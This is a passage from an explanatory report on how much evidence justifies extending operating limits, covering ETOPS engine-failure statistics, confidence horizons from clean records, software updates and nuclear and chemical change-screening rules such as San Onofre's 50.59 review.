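Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the engines fail independently, meaning that the first failure does not make the second more likely. A fuel problem can cause both engines to fail. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines after a fuel leak that its crew had not recognised, and glided to a landing in the Azores. Contaminated fuel or volcanic ash can also stop every engine on an aircraft.

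Maintenance errors are another shared cause, because a mechanic who fits a part wrongly on one engine may repeat the mistake on the next. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly installed their magnetic chip detectors, which catch metal particles in the oil. One engine's failure can also cause the other's, because the crew increases power on the remaining engine, which may fail under the extra load if it is worn.

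Even a rare shared cause can account for most double engine failures. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At the 180-minute standard, this adds 32 double failures per 100 million flights to the 2 from independent causes. Airlines were making about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day in the early 2000s. If all of them had lasted eight hours, independent failures alone would have stopped both engines about once in 140 years. With the shared cause included, it would have happened about once in eight years.

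The first of these figures is too low to check against experience, because two decades without such an event would be likely even if the true risk were several times higher. Shared causes are easier to find in the record. Five months before the Azores landing, a United 767 briefly lost power in both engines while climbing out of Hawaii. Defense Daily attributed both incidents to common causes.

The FAA also treats shared causes as the larger threat. Its precautions include not letting one person work on both engines at the same time, planning fuel cautiously and monitoring engine condition closely. The 2007 rule added a low-fuel alert that gives the crew enough warning to complete a diversion. These measures probably reduce the risk considerably, but the shutdown rate alone can't show by how much.

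### When the shutdown rate rises after approval

After granting an ETOPS approval, the FAA tracks the world fleet's 12-month shutdown rate. If the rate goes above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing to bring it down. It can then order repairs or changes to the approved configuration, or withdraw the approval.

Airlines also track their own rates, but these are harder to interpret. In the FAA's example, 100 twins that each fly ten hours a day log 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns and stay below the target of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten logs only 73,000, so a single shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 and keeps it above the target for a full year. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval over a high rate alone. The airline has to investigate, and the FAA can shorten its diversion limit or suspend the approval if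 it finds a systemic problem.

The rate also depends on what counts as a shutdown. Defense Daily noted that a crew can reduce a troubled engine to idle instead of stopping it, which keeps the event out of the rate and may make a serious failure more likely. The article suggested tracking both shutdowns and reductions to idle. Appendix K partly addresses this for new approvals by requiring manufacturers to also report cases in which an engine kept running but did not deliver the desired thrust.

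Regulators can quickly reverse an extension, as they did with the Boeing 787. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Several engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce discovered that some compressor blades vibrated at high thrust, which gradually weakened them. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that a diversion after one engine failed could keep the other at high thrust for a long time, making it more likely to fail too.

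The FAA acted without waiting for public comment. Its notice to foreign regulators, FAA's *CAN 2018 05* (2018), estimated that about 262 aircraft were affected worldwide. European regulators let engines with new or refurbished blades keep their full limit for 300 flight cycles. In January 2019 the FAA (2019) restricted ETOPS flights for 787-8s with other versions of the engine.

### The dispute over 207 minutes

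In February 1999 the US airlines' trade association, with leaders of two pilots' unions, asked the FAA for a 15% extension of the 180-minute limit. Bad weather or volcanic eruptions sometimes closed the diversion airports that twin-engine airliners needed in the North Pacific, so airlines had to delay flights or take longer routes. The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS) Operation Approval Criteria* (1999) reproduces the request.

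In a study included with the request, Boeing called a formal review of the 777's certification data "probably unnecessary". Boeing's twins had made nearly 1.4 million ETOPS flights, and none had needed a diversion of 180 minutes. This record shows that long diversions are rare, but it provides little evidence of how safely an aircraft would complete one.

Boeing did, however, redo part of the analysis. Its engineers repeated the calculations that assumed a 180-minute diversion, using 207 minutes instead, and left unchanged those that already covered 14 hours. The proposal also called for 222 minutes of cargo fire protection and a slightly lower shutdown rate of 0.019. Under the earlier formula, the extra 27 minutes alone would raise the estimate by 15%, but the lower shutdown rate would limit the increase to about 4%.

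The FAA received 44 comments, 12 of them opposed. FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) describes the objections of Airbus and the Allied Pilots Association, another pilots' union. They saw no need for the change, since poor weather would affect only a few days a year, and feared that some remote diversion airports would close. The union suspected that the real aim was to help Boeing sell the 777 as a replacement for aircraft with three or four engines. Airbus had a commercial reason to object, because its competing long-range aircraft, the A340, had four engines.

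Airbus, several pilots' unions and the French regulator also objected to the procedure, saying that major ETOPS policies belonged in regulations. One of these unions, the Air Line Pilots Association, had signed the airlines' request. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania*, an opinion article from around the same time, reported the same complaint about policy letters. Its author expected the FAA to approve 240 minutes next and thought this would seriously challenge existing safety levels. Britain's regulator wanted the manufacturer to reassess all the important systems for the longer diversion and the longest flight.

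The FAA replied that it had invited public comment on its ETOPS circulars and enforced them through each airline's operating conditions. It also narrowed the 207-minute extension to North Pacific flights for which conditions ruled out a 180-minute plan. Airlines had to record their reasons each time they used the extension and keep the records for at least three months. A United Airlines study suggested that about 10% to 15% of flights would use it. The study also found that the more direct routes could bring an aircraft closer to airports where it could land, which is probably the best safety argument for the extension.

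The critics were largely right about procedure. The FAA accepted that ETOPS needed formal regulations and in June 2000 asked an advisory committee to draft them, but it did not issue the final rule until January 2007, when the 207-minute policy had been in effect for almost seven years. The case against the extension itself was weaker, because Boeing had repeated the affected calculations and the FAA had restricted when airlines could use the extra time.

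### Approval before a full service record

With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve an aircraft for ETOPS before it had carried passengers. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the design faults that caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft. It must also test the engine, take the engine apart to look for damage, and fly full-length diversions with one engine off. A system for reporting and correcting problems starts during development and continues in service. Appendix K also allows an approach that combines service experience with testing. This requires at least 15,000 engine-hours of service, 6% of the usual figure, and most of the same tests.

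Tests mainly find the faults that engineers think to look for. Defense Daily reported that a Malaysia Airlines 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight in December 1999. The damage to the Trent 1000 blades built up with use, and a short test programme could easily miss that kind of fault. The fleet-wide shutdown target also does not apply to an aircraft approved early until its fleet reaches 250,000 engine-hours, so the usual statistical check is missing when the design is newest.

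The FAA argues that lessons from older aircraft, harder testing and fast reporting can make up for the missing service record. In 2003 it was confident enough to propose replacing the 777's required test of 1,000 flight cycles with a demonstration in ETOPS conditions.

The later record broadly supports the FAA. Worldwide, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while shutdown rates fell to less than half their 1980s level. The FAA once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but fleets reached 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design improvements and intensive maintenance aimed at keeping fleets below the maximum shutdown rate for ETOPS. This requirement gave manufacturers a strong commercial reason to fix small problems, though engines might have improved anyway.

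### What other systems could borrow

Much of this also applies outside aviation. Any organisation can demand stronger evidence for a longer limit, approve the product and its operator separately, and list the systems that work only for a limited time. It can also keep the power to shorten the limit and require a record of each exceptional use.

The statistical part is much harder to copy. The FAA's example fleet of 100 twins would log 250,000 engine-hours in about four months. A chemical plant with one inspection robot running eight hours a day would need about 86 years to log as many hours. The engine record also remains useful because the approved configuration changes slowly and the FAA controls the required changes. A company that replaces its software every month has to restart the count or show that the old hours still apply. Failures must also be easy to count, but a wrong answer from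 software is much easier to miss than a stopped engine.

The large safety gain from a lower shutdown rate also depends on the two engines mostly failing separately. The risk of losing both then depends on the square of the shutdown rate, so halving that rate could allow a twin-engine airliner four times the diversion time at the same risk. Two copies of the same program, given the same input, may well make the same mistake. In that case the second copy adds little protection, and the risk is proportional to the failure rate itself, so halving the rate would justify only twice the running time at the same risk.

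## How much further operation does a clean record justify?

Airlines log so many engine-hours that the FAA usually has some engine shutdowns to count before it allows longer diversions. Most organisations that want to extend a limit have only a short record with no failures. If the chemical plant's robot has run for 200 hours without a mishap, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate is probably higher.

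Under the statistical "rule of three", a system that has had no failures in n trials has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With a failure rate of p per trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. For the robot, the upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5% per hour.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The probability that the system is better than the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

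Showing that a system meets a strict safety target takes a lot of testing. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as that average. The required distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. A fleet of 5,000 could do it in three months, but that would put thousands of unproven cars on public roads.

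The rule of three is a poor guide to how much longer a system may run. If the robot had a mishap rate of 1.5% per hour, it would have a 95% chance of a mishap in the next 200 hours. To keep the chance of a mishap below 5%, the plant could allow only about three more hours. That limit is very strict after 200 clean hours, because the calculation leaves out every other reason to trust the robot.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

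Civil aviation requires a catastrophic failure to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

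In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a similar target. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

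Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating from the falling failure rate to predict the program's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. The trend suggested that 23 fixes would be enough to meet the flight target, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

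Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows sharply because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

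Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the same target needs only 1.3 years of testing. But flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so testers cannot shorten its testing this way. Running two separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either, because nobody could test whether they fail independently at such low failure rates.

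These arguments are about extreme targets. For an ordinary target, testing may be enough, since 3,000 clean hours would support a bound of one mishap per 1,000 hours. For stricter targets, assessors also need evidence from the system's design and verification, and how much clean operation they need depends heavily on how much they trust that evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who was already 90% sure that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million, while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

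### Deriving the confidence horizon

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) aim to show that a mishap is unlikely during a limited amount of further operation, a more modest goal than showing that the failure rate is extremely low. The confidence horizon is the amount of further operation that a clean record supports at a chosen confidence level.

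The calculation starts with P, the probability, judged before the record began, that the system has no dangerous fault. A system with no such fault will never cause a mishap through its design. With probability 1 − P, the system has a fault that causes mishaps at some unknown rate.

Let P be the probability that the system has no fault, and x the chance that a faulty system gets through the past period without a mishap. The chance of a clean record is then P + (1 − P)x, where (1 − P)x is the chance that the system is faulty but had no mishap.

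Now suppose the organisation wants further operation that is k times as long as the past period. Past and future together are k + 1 times as long as the past alone, so a faulty system gets through both with probability x^(k+1). The chance that it gets through the past and then has a mishap is therefore x − x^(k+1). Multiplying this by 1 − P, the chance that there is a fault, and dividing by the chance of a clean record gives the chance of a mishap after a clean record:

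(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The value of x depends on the unknown fault rate, so the assessor calculates the chance of a mishap for every x between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest result. If P is right and the conditions stay the same, the actual chance cannot be higher than this, whatever the assessor believes about the possible fault rates.

### An example with 200 clean hours

Suppose that before the robot started work, the plant's engineers were 82% sure it had no dangerous fault. It has now run for 200 clean hours, and they want to run it for another 200, so k is 1. The table shows the result for three possible fault rates.

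| Average time between mishaps, if there is a fault | Chance of 200 clean hours with that fault (x) | Chance of a mishap in the next 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 2% | 0.4% |
| 270 hours | 48% | 5.0% |
| 2,000 hours | 90% | 1.6% |

A fault that causes a mishap every 50 hours would almost certainly have caused one during the 200 clean hours, and one that causes a mishap every 2,000 hours probably won't cause one in the next 200. The worst case is a fault that causes a mishap about every 270 hours, for which the chance of a mishap is just under 5%. The 200 clean hours therefore support 200 more with 95% confidence.

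If the engineers wanted 1,000 more hours instead, k would be 5 and the worst-case chance would rise to 11%. To bring it below 5%, they would need to have been about 92% sure at the start. The next table applies figures from Bishop and colleagues to the robot's 200 clean hours and gives the value of P needed for each confidence level.

| Further hours | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
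|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record greatly increases engineers' confidence in a short extension but adds almost nothing for a long one. If they were only 50% sure before the robot ran, they can now be 95% confident about the next 40 hours. To be 95% confident about the next 20,000 hours, they need to have been about 95% sure before it ran, so their confidence comes almost entirely from what they already knew.

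The engineers also must not count the record twice. P is their judgement from before the 200 hours, so the success of those hours is not a reason to raise it. 95% confidence leaves a one-in-20 chance of a mishap, which may be acceptable if the mishap is a scraped pipe but not if it is a death.

If the next 200 hours are also clean, the record is 400 hours long and supports another 400. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping", and it lets an organisation expand operation in steps while collecting evidence. But each step carries up to a 5% chance of a mishap, and if the plant keeps extending, the total can approach 18%, which was the engineers' original doubt about the robot.

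### Why a growing fleet uses up the horizon faster

The confidence horizon is a total amount of operation, so several machines use it up sooner than one. Five robots would use up a horizon of 200 hours after running for 40 hours each. A company can start 1,000 more copies of an AI agent within minutes, and they would use up a horizon of 1,000 hours in one hour.

A clean record supports a shorter period of further operation when a fleet is growing gradually than when its size is constant. Suppose a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, so that the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time. If k is 5, past and future operation together may be six times the past operation. The fleet reaches that total after √6, or about 2.45, times the period so far, so the horizon is about 1.45 times that period. The general multiple is √(k + 1) − 1. One clean year therefore supports about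 17 more months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

Suddenly expanding the fleet can sharply shorten the horizon. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and k is again 5. This record supports 600 more vehicle-months of operation, or ten years for those five vehicles. If the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. A manufacturer can therefore control the risk through its production rate.

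### When a clean record counts as evidence

The calculation is valid only if the system and its use stay the same, the past work is representative of the future work, and somebody notices every mishap.

Extending a running-time limit can break the assumption of unchanged use. If the robot's 200 hours consist of 50 four-hour runs, they support 50 more four-hour runs but not 25 eight-hour ones, because none of those runs went past four hours. A Patriot battery restarted every eight hours could have logged thousands of clean hours and still have lost its target after 20 hours of continuous operation. Changing the robot's authority or supervision raises the same problem. If an operator watched throughout the 200 hours, the record may be clean partly because the operator stepped in.

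It is also hard to make a small trial representative of later operation. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter conditions, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive. Similarly, METR's test tasks for AI agents may differ from a company's own work.

A long clean record can be misleading if conditions change slowly, because a long stretch of easy conditions can produce one even when the system isn't good enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated worst-case confidence for an assessor who doubts that successive outcomes are independent. This confidence rose at first as clean operation accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero.

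Missed mishaps weaken the record too. If supervisors notice only half of all mishaps, 200 hours without a reported one provide roughly as much evidence as 100 hours in which every mishap would have been noticed. If they never notice a particular kind of mishap, such as a wrong answer that looks right, the record contains no evidence about it. Bishop and colleagues would ideally count every event that could have caused an accident, but accept that analysts may have to count only serious accidents because those are logged.

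A system with no dangerous fault may also be unrealistic. The authors think one is plausible for a simple safety device, such as one that brakes when it detects a fixed obstacle, but generally not for complex functions based on machine learning. For those, P can instead be the probability that the failure rate is below some very small bound. A bound of one mishap per 100,000 hours, for example, adds at most about 1% to the risk over 1,000 hours, so the formula is still approximately right. Over much longer periods the added risk matters, and more clean hours alone cannot justify a prediction better than the bound. An assessor of an AI agent would still need good evidence for the strong claim that the agent is probably almost free of dangerous faults.

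### What an update does to the record

An update makes the system at least partly a different one. Engineers can't assume that a small software change has a small effect, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. The strict response is to start counting failure-free operation again from zero.

Bishop and colleagues accept that the old version's clean operation can count for the new one if the developer can convincingly show that the change has not made the system less safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens when the assessor is not certain of this. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as the average human driver.

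| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of just 1%, the new version needs 19 million miles. In the last row, it needs more miles than the old version did. The old version needed only 69 million because the assessor was already 90% sure that it met a very strict design goal. For the new version, the calculation assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the assessor has separate evidence that the new version meets the goal, starting again from zero may take fewer miles.

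Old evidence can also carry over in part when only the environment changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. In its example, a self-driving car moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer in the same city. The share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

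That method assumes the software does not change, and the paper leaves updates to future work. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) covers changes to systems as well as to their use. It combines the record from before the change with prior confidence that there are no faults.

A safety device's whole record may not still apply after an update, even if the update left the device alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that the device's success depends on which failures it has to catch, and the update can change those. For example, if the plant installs new navigation software, the robot may hit things at angles that its old bumper switch has never had to detect.

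Zhao and colleagues also reject a trend of improvement across versions as a basis for safety decisions, because any single update can still be worse than the last, and the trend will not show this until that version fails. They distrust the rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars as well. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and become slower to step in when they should, so the rate could fall without the car becoming safer.

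### What one mishap does to the argument

If P is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, a single mishap from such a fault reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because it shows that the system has one. Under this formula, no amount of clean operation afterwards can restore that confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If developers expect a car to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning.

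It becomes less reasonable as a fleet grows, because even an acceptably safe system will eventually have a mishap. If the system's true mishap rate is one per million trips, it has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first 100,000 trips and a 50% chance in the first 700,000. The paper therefore recommends the method for the early deployment of complex systems, and for simple machines that should never have a mishap in their working lives.

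Other calculations can still support further operation after a failure, but they need more detailed prior beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the assessor needs grounds to believe that the system may be very reliable without being perfect. In one example, an assessor with very weak prior beliefs wants 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of failure. The assessor must first observe 46,861 uses if none fails, 52,320 if one fails and 75,760 if two fail.

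Starting a new record after a repair, with the failure left out, can be too optimistic because the repair may not have worked. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

The log should also record what kind of failure happened, such as whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred may conclude that a modest amount of clean operation will restore confidence. If the assessor knows which kind it was, the worst-case calculation can require about 1,000 times as much clean operation, or show that no amount is enough.

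### Doubt about the original assessment

P therefore matters a great deal, but Bishop and colleagues leave open how to choose it. They cite carefully developed systems that had serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Their 2024 argument that such doubt dominates the risk of a new system therefore also applies to P. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an aircraft's makers claim that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of the claim and has no idea how high the chance could be if it is wrong. The upper bound on the chance of a mishap on the first flight is then about 10%.

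Clean operation lowers the bound slowly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, the claim is one accident in 100,000 missions, and the assessor is 80% sure of it. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the bound is about one in 10,000, still ten times the claimed rate.

A backup argument helps more at the start. Suppose the aircraft's makers could also show, almost beyond doubt, that the chance of a mishap per flight is at most one in 1,000 even if their main claim is wrong. The bound on the chance of a mishap on the first flight would fall from one in 10 to about one in 10,000. After enough clean flights, the backup argument stops helping, because the record already rules out mishap rates above one in 1,000.

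The paper also recommends that companies and regulators study how often approved safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and by how much. This would give assessors a factual starting point for P. Without that data, the plant's engineers would have little basis for choosing between 0.82 and 0.92, even though the higher figure allows the robot to run five times as long.

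## Which rules decide whether a change needs a new assessment?

The plant's engineers would be tempted to choose 0.92 because it lets the robot run for longer. People who want an extension face a similar temptation to decide that it needs no new risk assessment, so in some industries the law partly makes that decision for them. A rule can require a re-assessment of every change. It can also require the organisation to carry out change screening and seek approval only for the changes that the screening flags. Or a regulator can approve certain changes in advance, together with the tests they must pass.

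### Three designs in one power station

A US nuclear plant works under all three. Its licence contains technical specifications, which set its most important operating limits, such as how long a safety pump may be out of service. Changing one of these generally requires a licence amendment, so NRC staff review the request and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The plant screens most other changes itself. Since about 2009, plants have also been able to lengthen the time between safety tests by using a method the NRC approved in advance.

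The best argument for re-assessing every change is that nobody has to guess which changes matter. Uber thought it was changing how its staff took notes, and a screening step would have relied on the same people to notice that they were also removing an observer. But re-assessing every change causes delay, and reviewers who see hundreds of trivial changes may stop reading closely.

Screening avoids much of that cost. A plant makes many changes over its lifetime, and the regulator has a limited number of experts. Dapas, Dean and Tracy, who were senior NRC officials, defend the nuclear screen on these grounds in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (2015). They argue that it directs staff attention to the changes with regulatory or safety significance.

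With advance approval, the company and the regulator agree on the pass mark before anyone has seen the results or spent money on a launch, which is when it is easiest to be strict. The company can then make improvements quickly. But advance approval works only for changes that someone can describe and test beforehand.

### The eight questions in the US nuclear rule

The nuclear screen is a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives in full. The plant's staff first decide whether a proposal counts as a change to the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report, the document that supports its licence. If it does, they answer eight questions, and a single "yes" means the plant needs a licence amendment before making the change. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to the chemical plant's robot, which the rule doesn't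 cover.

| Would the change... | What a "yes" might look like for the robot |
|---|---|
| make a known accident more than minimally more frequent? | Longer runs cause more collisions |
| make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | The bumper switch wears out sooner |
| make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse? | The robot cracks a pipe when no crew is there to isolate it |
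| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | The bumper switch fails when nobody has a stop button |
| make a new type of accident possible? | The robot closes the wrong valve |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result? | A navigation fault now moves a valve, where it used to only stop the robot |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | The nearest equivalent is a pipe's pressure limit |
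| depart from the calculation methods in the safety report? | A new formula gives the battery a longer life |

The last question prevents a plant from getting a better result just by changing its method of calculation. A plant may alter part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and it may switch to another method if the NRC has approved that method for the same use.

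The screen would work well on a request to let the robot close valves, because that makes a new type of accident possible. It is less certain to catch a reduction in supervision. The procedures in a nuclear safety report include the actions operators are assumed to take and how quickly they respond, which is the kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots and MCAS. A plant that wanted to remove an operator the report relies on would therefore have to answer the questions. But if the report never mentions the person, as with the day crew who used to free the stuck robot, the change may not reach the second stage.

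Another problem is that the regulation puts no number on "minimal". The plant also compares each proposal with a safety report that is treated as already including earlier changes, even those made since its last formal update. Suppose a plant makes ten changes that each raise the frequency of an accident by 5%, and considers each one minimal. Together they raise it by 63%, but none of the eight questions covers the total. The same weakness let the Challenger engineers accept more damage from one flight to the next.

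### Who answers the questions: the case of San Onofre

The plant's staff answer all eight questions themselves. They must write down their reasons, but they only have to send the NRC a summary, at least once every 24 months. A change may therefore have been in use for almost two years before the NRC receives the summary. NRC inspectors check a sample of the answers.

Southern California Edison, which operated the San Onofre plant in California, installed new steam generators in one reactor in January 2010 and in the other in January 2011. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Edison concluded from the eight questions that the replacement needed an amendment only for some changes to the technical specifications. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation beforehand and found nothing wrong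 with it.

On 31 January 2012 one of the newer generators leaked. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But a design error had made conditions inside the generators more severe than expected, causing the tubes to vibrate, and more than 100 had worn against each other after less than a year of service. Edison proposed restarting the other reactor at no more than 70% power, for at most 150 days before the next tube inspection. A licensing board ruled that the NRC's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013, and the NRC's commissioners later set the ruling aside.

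Members of Congress and public interest groups asked how a plant could replace such large components on its own authority. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the inquiry that followed also looked at whether a full amendment review could have found the problem. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* reported that the inspector general concluded there was "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept Edison's answer. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office believed that Edison should have asked for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the flawed design.

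Dapas and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the screen decides only who has to approve a change. A plant is supposed to show that the change is safe before answering the eight questions, and a separate regulation, which Edison violated, requires it to verify the design. Edison's engineers did not know about the error, so they could not have reported it in their answers, however honest and careful they were. The follow-up inspections also found that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule.

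The staff are probably right about the rule, though they were also defending their own agency's work. Their argument doesn't settle whether a second team of experts would have noticed the error in an amendment review. The former official is confident that the team would have, but this is hard to test because the official already knew about the leak. The case matters for designing a screen because a screen repeats any mistakes in the engineering it relies on.

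San Onofre's screen had smaller failures too, although none of them caused the leak. The inspector general found that the first-stage screening omitted at least 14 calculation methods that had changed with the new generators. Edison had also switched computer programs and treated the switch as a change within a method, when it should have asked whether the NRC had approved the new program for that use. The NRC rated this as a minor violation because the switch was unlikely to need approval. A sentence in the industry's guidance, which the NRC had endorsed, could also mislead plants about which version of a method to use for comparison.

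The safety report was also out of date. According to World Nuclear News, earlier inspections had identified many changes to the steam generators over 25 years that the report did not reflect. Edison submitted six updates in ten years, but NRC staff documented reviews of only two. All eight questions depend on the report, so errors in it weaken all the answers. The NRC responded with training and clearer guidance but saw no need for more inspection hours.

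### Management of change in chemical plants

Chemical plants have a broader duty with less outside control. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the US workplace-safety regulator, applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. Employers need a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, they must consider:

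- its technical basis
- its impact on safety and health
- what it does to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer then has to train the affected staff before start-up and update the safety information. This comes close to requiring a new assessment for every change, because small changes are not exempt. But the employer decides how thorough the assessment is, and no regulator approves the result. The question about time is useful for extensions because someone has to state whether a longer run is for one weekend or permanent.

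The standard also partly addresses gradual drift. At least every five years, a team that includes someone with experience of the process must update the whole hazard analysis to match the current plant. Small changes that each looked harmless would then come up for review together.

The one exception is a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. For example, replacing a worn valve with a new one built to the same specification needs no review. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2006) considered a case in which the maintenance manager decides that a change was a replacement in kind. The management-of-change rule doesn't require the employer to keep a file proving this, although another part of the standard requires up-to-date information on the equipment. Inspectors may therefore find it hard to check decisions to skip the review. Some states require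 more. Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* requires employers to document whether a change creates a new hazard or worsens an old one, and it explicitly covers temporary repairs.

OSHA's list of changes doesn't mention staffing, so an employer who halves the number of people watching a process might see no change to manage unless a written procedure also changes. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, has treated this as a gap in practice. Its report *Three Catastrophic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents at Honeywell Geismar* (2025) lists the management of organisational and personnel change among the safety issues for an explosion at a Louisiana plant in January 2023.

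### Changes that never reach the form

The duty only helps if someone recognises the change. In August 2025 an explosion at US Steel's Clairton coke works in Pennsylvania killed two people and injured 11. Workers had been cleaning a gas valve with pressurised water while closing it. Water filled the space between the valve's two gates, and the pressure burst its cast-iron body, which dated from 1953. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026), employees had informally used water on valves for at least three years, although the company's procedure did not mention it.

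No one at Clairton had to fill in a form proposing to use water. The Patriot crews didn't need one to leave their batteries on either. The board's summary on Clairton lists an informal procedure, badly placed buildings and a weak safety management system as causes. It doesn't cover management of change, so it isn't evidence that a review would have saved anyone. But an engineer asked to approve using water might well have asked where it goes when both gates are shut.

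A company can also complete a review and still leave the hazard in place. In October 2021, a corroded gasket failed at the Honeywell plant in Louisiana and fatally sprayed a worker with hydrogen fluoride. Safety+Health's *Safety board urges chemical industry to follow through on corrective actions* reports that the company had known since 2007 that the gasket material was prone to corrosion and had carried out management-of-change evaluations, but it did not remove the gasket from service in time.

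### Lengthening the time between nuclear safety tests

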